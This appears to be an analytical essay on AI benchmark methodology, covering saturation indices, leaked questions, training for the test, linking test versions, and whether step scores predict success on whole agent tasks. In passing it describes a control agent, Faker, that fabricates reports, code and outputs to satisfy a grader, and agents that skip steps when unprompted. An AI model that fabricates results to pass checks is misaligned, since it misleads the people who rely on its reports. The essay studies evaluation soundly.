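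How long a test stays useful also depends on how much its items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a modest gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A narrow test can avoid this by including items at many levels of difficulty, as the running-sum test does by adding more words.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the top models are too close to tell apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the top five spanned 11.4 points and the index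 was 0.22. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how the formula adjusts for test size. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test of *N* items as if it had √*N*, so MATH-500 counts as about 22 items. If all 500 were counted, the same scores would give an index of about 0.14, which the study classes as low. The order of the benchmarks is much more stable than the count (rank correlation 0.92). Age and a small number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though the effect of size is partly built into the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error.

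Akhtar and colleagues did not compare narrow benchmarks with broad ones. They suggest that broad collections such as BIG-Bench resist overfitting, but they excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked current results. Two of their case studies suggest the opposite. LiveBench, which averages over mathematics, coding, language and other categories, had an index of 0.99, while LiveCodeBench, which covers only code, had 0.77. Two benchmarks are weak evidence, though, and the top models on LiveBench had stalled together at about 79%, below the ceiling.

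### Two fast rises

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later put GPT-5 Pro at 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The test was nearly saturated 14 months after its launch.

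The endpoints are not quite comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Epoch AI had also raised the models' token budget tenfold in November 2025, according to its page on the old version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 flawed problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the old test would mean only about 8% on the 31 sound problems.

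Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, rose from near zero to near the maximum in 18 months. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, treats anything below 5% as noise. By December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. Mowshowitz quotes a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

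Neither Tier 4 nor ARC-AGI-2 is clearly narrow. Tier 4 covers one subject, and mathematical ability varies somewhat separately from other skills. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra leads on a scale built from mathematics benchmarks but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on one built from software benchmarks. However, Tier 4's problems range from number theory to category theory, and solving one can take specialist knowledge, a new idea and a lot of programming. ARC-AGI-2 looks narrower because it has a single format and needs almost no specialist knowledge, but lyadalachanchu's guide lists it among the wide tests, which it describes as probing some mix of broad reasoning, tool use and long-term planning.

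ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration and planning together, and its designers reject games that only scale up a single mechanic. If breadth protected a test, ARC-AGI-3 should have lasted longer than the other two tests. Frontier models scored below 1% on it in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had almost finished it in ARC Prize's adapted set-up, though not in the standard one. These histories don't include a clearly narrow test for comparison, but they don't support the idea that complicated tests saturate slowly.

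### Leaked questions

If a model can solve a share *p* of the items unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them, its expected score is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). A model that can solve 60% and has memorised a quarter of the answers scores 70%, a gain of 10 points. A model that can solve 90% gains only 2.5 points from memorising the same share. Contamination therefore inflates the scores of weak models most, and in this example it shrinks a true gap of 30 points to 22.5.

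The formula includes the share of items that leaked but not the number of skills tested. A short test is easy to leak completely because someone can post all of it on one web page. A large, broad benchmark can also leak completely if it is published as a single download, as MMLU was.

New questions can reveal a leak because a model can't have memorised them. The usual example is the AIME, an American competition exam with 30 new problems a year. lyadalachanchu states that models do significantly better on the 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones, and that people find the two exams about equally hard. From this, lyadalachanchu concludes that the 2024 answers must have leaked into training data. lyadalachanchu's guide gives no figures for the models' scores or the exams' difficulty.

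Even a large gap would be weak evidence of leakage. For a model that gets about 80% right, the difference between its scores on two sets of 30 problems has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a gap of less than 20 points could easily be chance. Testing more models helps little, because they all answer the same 60 problems. The 2024 exam may also have been easier for models without being easier for people. A better comparison would include models trained before either exam took place. If they also did better on the 2024 problems, leakage could not be the reason, and only a larger gap among later models would suggest it.

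A well-known replication in image classification, described by Koyejo in *Compass and certificate*, shows the same difficulty. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, which had been standard tests for years. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Koyejo calls the new test a harder draw from the same task, so the drop alone does not show that anyone had overfitted to the old one. The stable order is better evidence about overfitting, because heavy overfitting by only some models would have changed it. ImageNet is a fairly narrow test, and after years of reuse its ranking of models still held nearly intact on new data, though its scores did not.

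Evaluators can avoid the problem of unequal years by holding back some items from the start. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference significant. Tier 4 has so few problems that the standard error of the gap is about 14 points, so this comparison could have detected only a very large leak.

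### Training for the test

A developer can raise a model's test score without seeing the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a method that works for any puzzle whose solution a program can check. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind and solves them. The developer keeps the solutions that pass the check, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a private test question will usually resemble something the model has practised.

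The foundation believes that this happened to its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. One clue is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code, although its prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. Since the code is public, this doesn't show that private puzzles had leaked or how much of the score came from practice.

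Such training should take less work for one skill than for many. A developer needs only one way to generate items and one way to check them, whereas a ten-skill average needs ten of each, and perfecting one skill raises the average by only a tenth as much. On a compound task, weakness in other skills can keep most of the gain from showing in the score. *Benchmark Profiling* provides some direct evidence of this. It found that scores on code-generation benchmarks, which draw on several abilities, rose only modestly after narrow fine-tuning.

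Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* shows how cheaply a model can gain on one test format. A small model trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, more than many large language models. Its score of only 7% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show that it learned nothing general, because large general models fell at least as far. OpenAI's o4-mini, tested on a different set of puzzles, scored 41.8% on the first test and 2.4% on the second.

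Training for a test can produce a real improvement in the skill. If a model practises millions of random additions and can then add any two numbers, it has learned to add, and its higher score is accurate. ARC scores are harder to interpret because the test is meant to measure how well a model handles puzzles unlike those it has practised. Training on grid puzzles can make a model better at them while making its score useless as evidence about unfamiliar problems.

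shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, suggests a way for designers to think this through before release. They should imagine training a model on similar items until it scores 90%, then ask what that model would still be unable to do. On some multiple-choice tests it might not need to read the questions. shash42 and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the answer options alone, and at least half of MMMU Pro, a test about images, turned out to be answerable without the image. A gain of that kind disappears when the evaluator changes the format, while a gain in the skill should survive new wording and items outside the range used in training.

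Broad tasks have shortcuts too. PostTrainBench is meant to measure progress towards automated AI research by giving an agent ten hours on one H100 processor to improve small language models. shash42 reports that the two best agents mostly trained the small models on reasoning copied from stronger ones. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so success with this method is weak evidence that AI could improve the best models.

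Rankings are less reliable here than in the ImageNet replication. Koyejo points out that developers train for a given kind of task to different degrees, which can change the order of their models even if nobody has cheated. An evaluator who tracks several developers' results on a narrow test may therefore mistake extra training on that kind of task for greater progress.

### Remedies and their costs

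A program can generate new items for every run and make them harder as models improve. This suits narrow tests particularly well, because a program that produces running sums is much easier to write than one that produces realistic software projects. But generated items follow patterns, which a developer can imitate in training. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between 14 benchmarks built from templates and 46 others.

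Keeping the tasks private, as TasteVal does, stops a model from memorising them but not from being trained on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation now argues that private items must differ in kind from the public examples, but this difference makes the public examples a poorer guide to what the test requires. Private items are also hard for outsiders to check, and the errors in FrontierMath remained for more than a year. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no more durable than public ones, but their sample included only four private benchmarks.

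Another remedy is a score without a fixed ceiling, such as a number of steps or TasteVal's compute multiplier. Where no such unit exists, designers can set extremely hard problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved mathematical problems and required a proof or disproof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. A benchmark this hard leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it gives very little information for comparing today's models. One run can also cost up to $20,400, at a budget of $300 per problem.

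Solutions to the FrontierMath Erdős problems will eventually enter training data. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the test, presumably removing the easiest problems first.

shash42 shows that a test can exaggerate later progress if its designer makes room for improvement by keeping only the items that current models fail. Suppose a model solves 70% of the candidate items and the designer keeps the other 30%, so the model starts at 0%. If its failures were pure chance, an equally good model would score 70% on the finished test. Real failures are not pure chance, so the score would be lower, but some of the apparent early progress would still come from the selection.

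### Linking an old version to a new one

Regularly replacing a test's items addresses both leaks and saturation, provided the new items are harder. ARC Prize is doing this with its puzzles, and 2026 is the last year for ARC-AGI-2 in the official contest, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in the final results, up from 24.03% a year earlier. However, replacement prevents direct comparison of scores over time, because 50% on a new version may represent more skill than 80% on the old one.

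To compare scores on an old test with scores on its replacement, an evaluator can run some of the same models on both. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 1 on the new one, so the new test divides the odds by four. If a later model scores 70% on the new test, its odds are 2.33 to 1. Multiplying by four gives 9.3 to 1, so it would score about 90% on the old test. This assumes that both tests measure the same skill and separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

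The models used to link two versions of a test must also score well away from 0% and 100% on both. Seven systems took both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. They scored between 17% and 56% on the first, but all scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on the second, within the range that the designers treat as noise. The second test appears to divide the odds of a correct answer by between 13 and 50, depending on the system. A link built on those results would be nearly useless. A better one would need later models, released before scores on the first version approached 100%.

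The alternative is to carry some items over. The revision of FrontierMath Tier 4 left 31 of the 50 problems unchanged, so an evaluator could compare old and new models on those. Epoch AI has also rerun some earlier models on the revised version. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI found that scores across the whole benchmark rose while the ranking stayed broadly similar.

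Shared items are the oldest in the test and the most likely to have leaked, which is the problem that replacement was meant to solve. If newer models have memorised them, the fresh items will look harder than they are, and the link will exaggerate how much the models have improved. Shared models avoid this only if the old test has not leaked into their training data, and developers sometimes withdraw old models. An evaluator who plans to replace a test should therefore run the current models on both versions before retiring the old one.

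## What narrow scores say about whole tasks

A narrow test can isolate its skill, stay free of leaks and separate the newest models without showing whether a model can complete a whole task, which is what most people want to know. A company choosing an agent wants one that can finish a piece of work. A government assessing risk wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, and a score for writing one exploit is only part of the answer. The best argument for broad tests is that isolating a skill removes things that whole tasks depend on, such as deciding what to do next, passing results from one step to another and noticing that an earlier step went wrong.

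AstaBench tests AI agents on more than 2,400 scientific research problems in four categories. Three cover parts of the work: understanding the literature, writing and running code, and analysing data. The fourth covers whole projects, giving an agent a research idea and asking for experiments, code and a report. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), GPT-5.5 beat every Claude model on all three component categories, yet Claude Opus 4.7 led overall, by 58.0% to 52.9%. The overall score is a plain average of the four categories, so Opus 4.7 must have been more than 20 points ahead on whole projects. Anyone choosing between the two by component scores would have picked the agent that scored lower on whole projects, although a Claude model grades that category, which may favour Claude agents somewhat.

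### Coverage against precision

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In their 1957 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser borrowed two terms from communications engineering. A test's bandwidth is how much it covers, and its fidelity is how precisely it measures each thing. When testing time is fixed, increasing one reduces the other, and the right balance depends on the decision the test informs.

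The close competitors from the earlier comparison of subscores and totals show the size of the trade-off. Among them, general strength and each skill-specific strength have a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose a job depends equally on ten skills and the evaluator can run 1,000 items.

| Use of the 1,000 items | Variation explained in one skill | Variation explained in the whole job |
|---|---|---|
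| All on that one skill | 95% | 52% |
| 100 on each of ten skills | 50% | 92% |

Each test is good for its own purpose and mediocre for the other's. However, the calculation treats the job as an average of its skills, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another, whereas in many jobs one failed step can ruin the result.

### Ten steps at 90%

The simplest way to estimate the success rate on such jobs is to multiply the success rates of the steps. If a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. Raising every step to 95% would increase that to 60%, while perfecting a single step would increase it only to 39%. Errors in the step scores also compound. If the isolated tests overstate the agent's success rate in the real task by 3 points per step, the true completion rate is 0.87^10,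 or 25%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Even if no mistake can be repaired, scores of 90% on each of ten steps are compatible with any overall success rate from 0 to 90%. If the same 10% of runs go wrong at every step, the other 90% succeed. If every run goes wrong at exactly one step, and the failures are spread evenly across the steps, each step still scores 90% but no run succeeds. A limited budget pushes results toward the second case, since an agent that spends most of its time getting the method right may have none left for the statistics.

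Agents can also repair their mistakes. Suppose a mistake spoils the work until the agent fixes it, and the agent has a 50% chance of fixing it at each later step. The agent finishes the ten steps with sound work 83% of the time. With only a 5% chance of repair per step, that falls to 46%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a fuller version of this model, in which an unrepaired error can also end the run, and finds that whether an agent survives a long run depends mainly on its recovery rate.

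Success can also fall below the simple product, as it did on the linked mathematics problems in *h1*, because a step may be harder in the middle of a task than on its own. Sinha and colleagues found that errors can also cause further errors. This doesn't lower the 35%, which already counts a run as failed from its first mistake. It matters when repair is possible, because an agent that makes new mistakes while an earlier one is uncorrected is less likely to recover.

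Agents can probably fix a mistake when they get feedback about it, which would explain why two studies seem to disagree about recovery. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied agents in three fields where people already use them for long tasks, and found that they seldom recovered from a first mistake and rarely even noticed it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported, though one model got 468 rejections for invalid building sites before succeeding with seven commands. But agents tended to drop details and final steps when no error message prompted them. Step tests won't reveal this reliance on feedback unless some of them contain a mistake that triggers no error message.

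*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It suggests that real runs tend to go either well or very badly. That resembles the case where failures fall in the same runs, so the product would underestimate how often an agent succeeds and hide how badly it can fail.

### What AstaBench's 3% counts

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) uses the multiplication rule to explain why good agents almost never finish a whole project. On the harder of its two end-to-end tests, the best agent completed 68.2% of the required steps on average but only 3% of the 40 projects perfectly. Ten steps with a 70% chance of success each would all succeed about 3% of the time (0.7^10). Ai2 repeated the figures in April 2026 as roughly 60–70% and 3%, but they describe agents from the first round of results in August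 2025, not GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

Three per cent of 40 projects is one project, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 10%. Each "step" is an item on the project's marking list, a yes-or-no question such as whether the agent ran a significance test. A language model answers it by checking the agent's report, code and output files. As a control, Bragg and colleagues included an agent called Faker, which invents all three without doing any research. Faker met 25.4% of the items and completed no project. Part of the 68.2% may therefore reflect plausible writing, although Ai2 now uses a grading model that is stricter about fabricated results.

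A later result is a better test of the multiplication rule. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a research agent that met 416 of 507 items, or 82.1%, and completed four of the 40 projects. Projects averaged 12.7 items, so if failures were independent, the agent would be expected to complete 0.821^12.7, or about 8%, of the projects, which is roughly three. The standard deviation of the projects' scores was 11.9 points, only slightly above the 11 or so expected from independent failures.

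Some failures did share a cause. A project on extracting medication details from clinical notes required two specific language models that the agent couldn't access, so the items that depended on them failed and the project scored 54%. Across the 40 projects, though, such linked failures were too rare to invalidate the rule.

This agreement supports multiplying item scores measured within a project. It is much weaker evidence for multiplying scores from isolated tests, because the agent had to plan the project, keep track of it and connect its parts to earn any of the project's items. The 82.1% therefore already reflects much of the difficulty that isolated tests would remove.

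### An instruction file alone and among alternatives

Testing the same thing alone and alongside others is one way to measure what isolated tests miss. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, an NVIDIA system that does this for what software companies call skills. A skill in this sense is an instruction file, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent can open when a request seems to call for it, rather than a capability of the model.

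ACES runs an agent on the same task with and without the file, and the difference in score is the file's lift. It can measure lift with no other files available, or with a fixed set of other files present in both runs, such as files on reading logs or planning a release. Kevin and colleagues define the routing premium as the second lift minus the first. If a file adds 0.30 alone and 0.20 among others, the premium is −0.10. The benefit could shrink because the agent opens the wrong file or because the other files already provide some of the help.

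Kevin and colleagues treat a premium near zero as a warning that the description of a file doesn't distinguish the file from its neighbours. But zero could just as well be the ideal result, because an agent that always chose the right file would get the same benefit in both settings. Kevin and colleagues define the premium but report no measured values.

Their closest evidence is a stress test with five files. When the agent could see only the file it needed, it passed 72.5% of the time. With 50 files visible, it passed 55% of the time and took five times as long. The average lift hardly changed between one file and 20, so the other files did little to reduce the needed file's benefit until there were many of them. A test with a single file would not have shown the problem.

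In the main results, instruction files raised the average score across 947 paired cases from 0.533 to 0.746, but they lowered the score in 87 of those cases. Inspecting the files without running them did not help predict which would work. Across 62 files, a score for structure and documentation had a correlation of −0.02 with the measured improvement.

An evaluator could apply the same subtraction to a real capability. Suppose a model adds columns of numbers correctly 98% of the time when that is the whole task, but 85% of the time when adding them is part of writing a financial report. The 13-point gap is the drop in accuracy that the isolated test misses, at least for that kind of report.

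### Missing work and missing variants

Testing whole tasks doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to kinds of work. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Management work is 88% digital but receives 1.4% of the benchmark effort, and legal work is 70% digital but receives 0.3%.

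A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop has 12,251 shopping tasks and reaches 8.7% of the study's broad areas of work, whereas GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, reaches 47.8%. Both figures are generous, because an area counts as covered if a single task matches it. Employment is an imperfect guide to what evaluators should test, since an agent that can program may be able to use software to do other kinds of work. But someone who prefers broad benchmarks for their resemblance to real jobs should still check which jobs they resemble, because a high score on software repairs is weak evidence that an agent can run a department.

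The same problem exists within a single skill. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 benchmark items. A user describes a task, such as writing a function in Python, and the tool returns the items that seem closest. A language model judged 87% of the results relevant for Python, 48% for Rust and 10% for Go. These are shares of the search results, not of all the items, but an ordinary keyword search showed the same pattern. A "code generation" score may therefore mostly measure performance in Python, and a company that writes in Go would learn little from it.

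Tests that share a name can also rank models differently. Diddee and colleagues compared eight models on established tests and on relevant items that their tool found elsewhere. On questions about Hinduism, models near the top of a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom on items where the task was to find the likeliest continuation of a passage. Knowing which god rides an elephant is a different skill from continuing an article about how to study Hinduism. Small sets of items also give unstable rankings, so the researchers allowed for the disagreement that a random subset of the original test would produce. For some uses, the rankings still disagreed substantially.

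### Three tests of research taste

"Research taste" now refers to at least three different measurements. TASTE tests whether models can tell which of two proposals experienced researchers would prefer. TasteVal measures how efficiently a model uses compute to reach the experts' results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tests whether models can choose worthwhile experiments for themselves and predict their results.

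Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five cheap experiments working alone and five as a team of copies. It estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked each set of five by how worthwhile the experiments were. A separate agent then attempted every experiment. Three models judged the results, and two others checked for earlier work. Together, they considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new.

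The forecasts contained some information. Kanke scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that always gave the pass rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well. The agents scored 0.006 better than the fresh copy, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The agents' top-ranked experiment was also the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but this was not clearly better than picking the experiment the agent had written first.

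The tests can favour different models. Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher compute multiplier than GPT-6 Astra on TasteVal, though their intervals overlapped. In rTaste, the reviewers thought 42 of GPT-6 Astra's 70 experiments went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have listed, compared with 10 of Opus 5.5's 65. Models made all the judgements in rTaste, and there was no human baseline, so the gap may partly reflect what models find surprising. Even so, a forecast that uses one of these tests to measure "research taste" could be wrong about results on the others.

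### Diagnosing a failure

Defenders of narrow tests can still argue that a whole-task score is nearly useless for finding out why an agent failed. For example, Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 on AstaBench's research projects doesn't show what GPT-5.5 lacked.

The marking lists for the Qiushi agent provide detail that its 10% completion rate leaves out. Of the 40 projects, 16 lacked repeated runs or statistical tests, 11 lacked a core part of the method, and 8 lacked experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes. Four projects were complete, and another eight scored at least 90%. Since no project had more than 17 items, each of those eight must have missed exactly one. Fixing those items would have raised the number of completed projects to 12.

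A marking list shows where an agent failed but not fully why. An agent may skip repeated runs because it doesn't know how to do them, doesn't see the need or has used up its budget. An isolated test can help to separate these explanations. If the agent is asked only to run the experiment five times and analyse the results, and does so correctly, then it skipped the repeated runs in the full project for some reason other than not knowing how to do them.

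A low score on one step can also rule out reliable success on a whole task. If the task requires that step, and the agent has no second attempt and no way round it, the agent can't succeed on the whole task more often than on the step. A score of 2% would therefore be strong evidence that the agent will usually fail the task, provided the test gave the model a fair chance. A risk assessor could conclude much less from a score of 95%, because any of the other steps might still stop the agent. The assessor also needs to check that there is no way round the step, since a capable agent may find a route that the assessor didn't think of.

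### Testing the combination rule

Predicting success on a whole task from narrow scores requires a rule for combining them, and that rule also has to be tested. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) makes this possible for agents that operate software services by testing them on the separate steps of a long workflow and then on chains of the same steps. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate steps. Multiplying that rate over 20 steps predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-step chains, but it completed 72.7%.

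The rule looked accurate on two-step chains, where the predicted and actual success rates across the models tested were both about 84%, although large errors on individual workflows cancelled out. At 20 steps, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Part of this gap comes from the grading, which counts only the final answer, the final state of the system and the earlier checks that later steps need. An agent can therefore fail other intermediate checks and still pass. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest of the gap to genuine competence.

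Multiplication therefore gave predictions that were far too low for these workflows, far too high for the linked mathematics problems in *h1*, and roughly right for the Qiushi agent's projects. It also fitted best when Huang and colleagues combined two planning abilities. No single rule suits all of these cases, and a rule's accuracy on short tasks is poor evidence that it will hold on long ones.

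The obvious alternative is to average the component scores, which worked quite well for Zhu in predicting scores on imitations of professional work. In AstaBench's 2025 results, the average of the three component categories separated strong agents from weak ones but was no help in choosing between similar ones. It explains about 58% of the variation in end-to-end scores across 17 combinations of model and general-purpose scaffold, but that group includes some very weak models, which do badly at everything. Among the seven combinations with a component average between 31% and 39%, end-to-end scores ranged from 12.6% to 46.5% and had almost no correlation with the average (0.06).

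A rule that included the chance of recovering from a mistake might do better than multiplying or averaging. To test this, an evaluator would have to estimate that chance on one set of tasks, then use it to predict how models left out of the estimate perform on other tasks.
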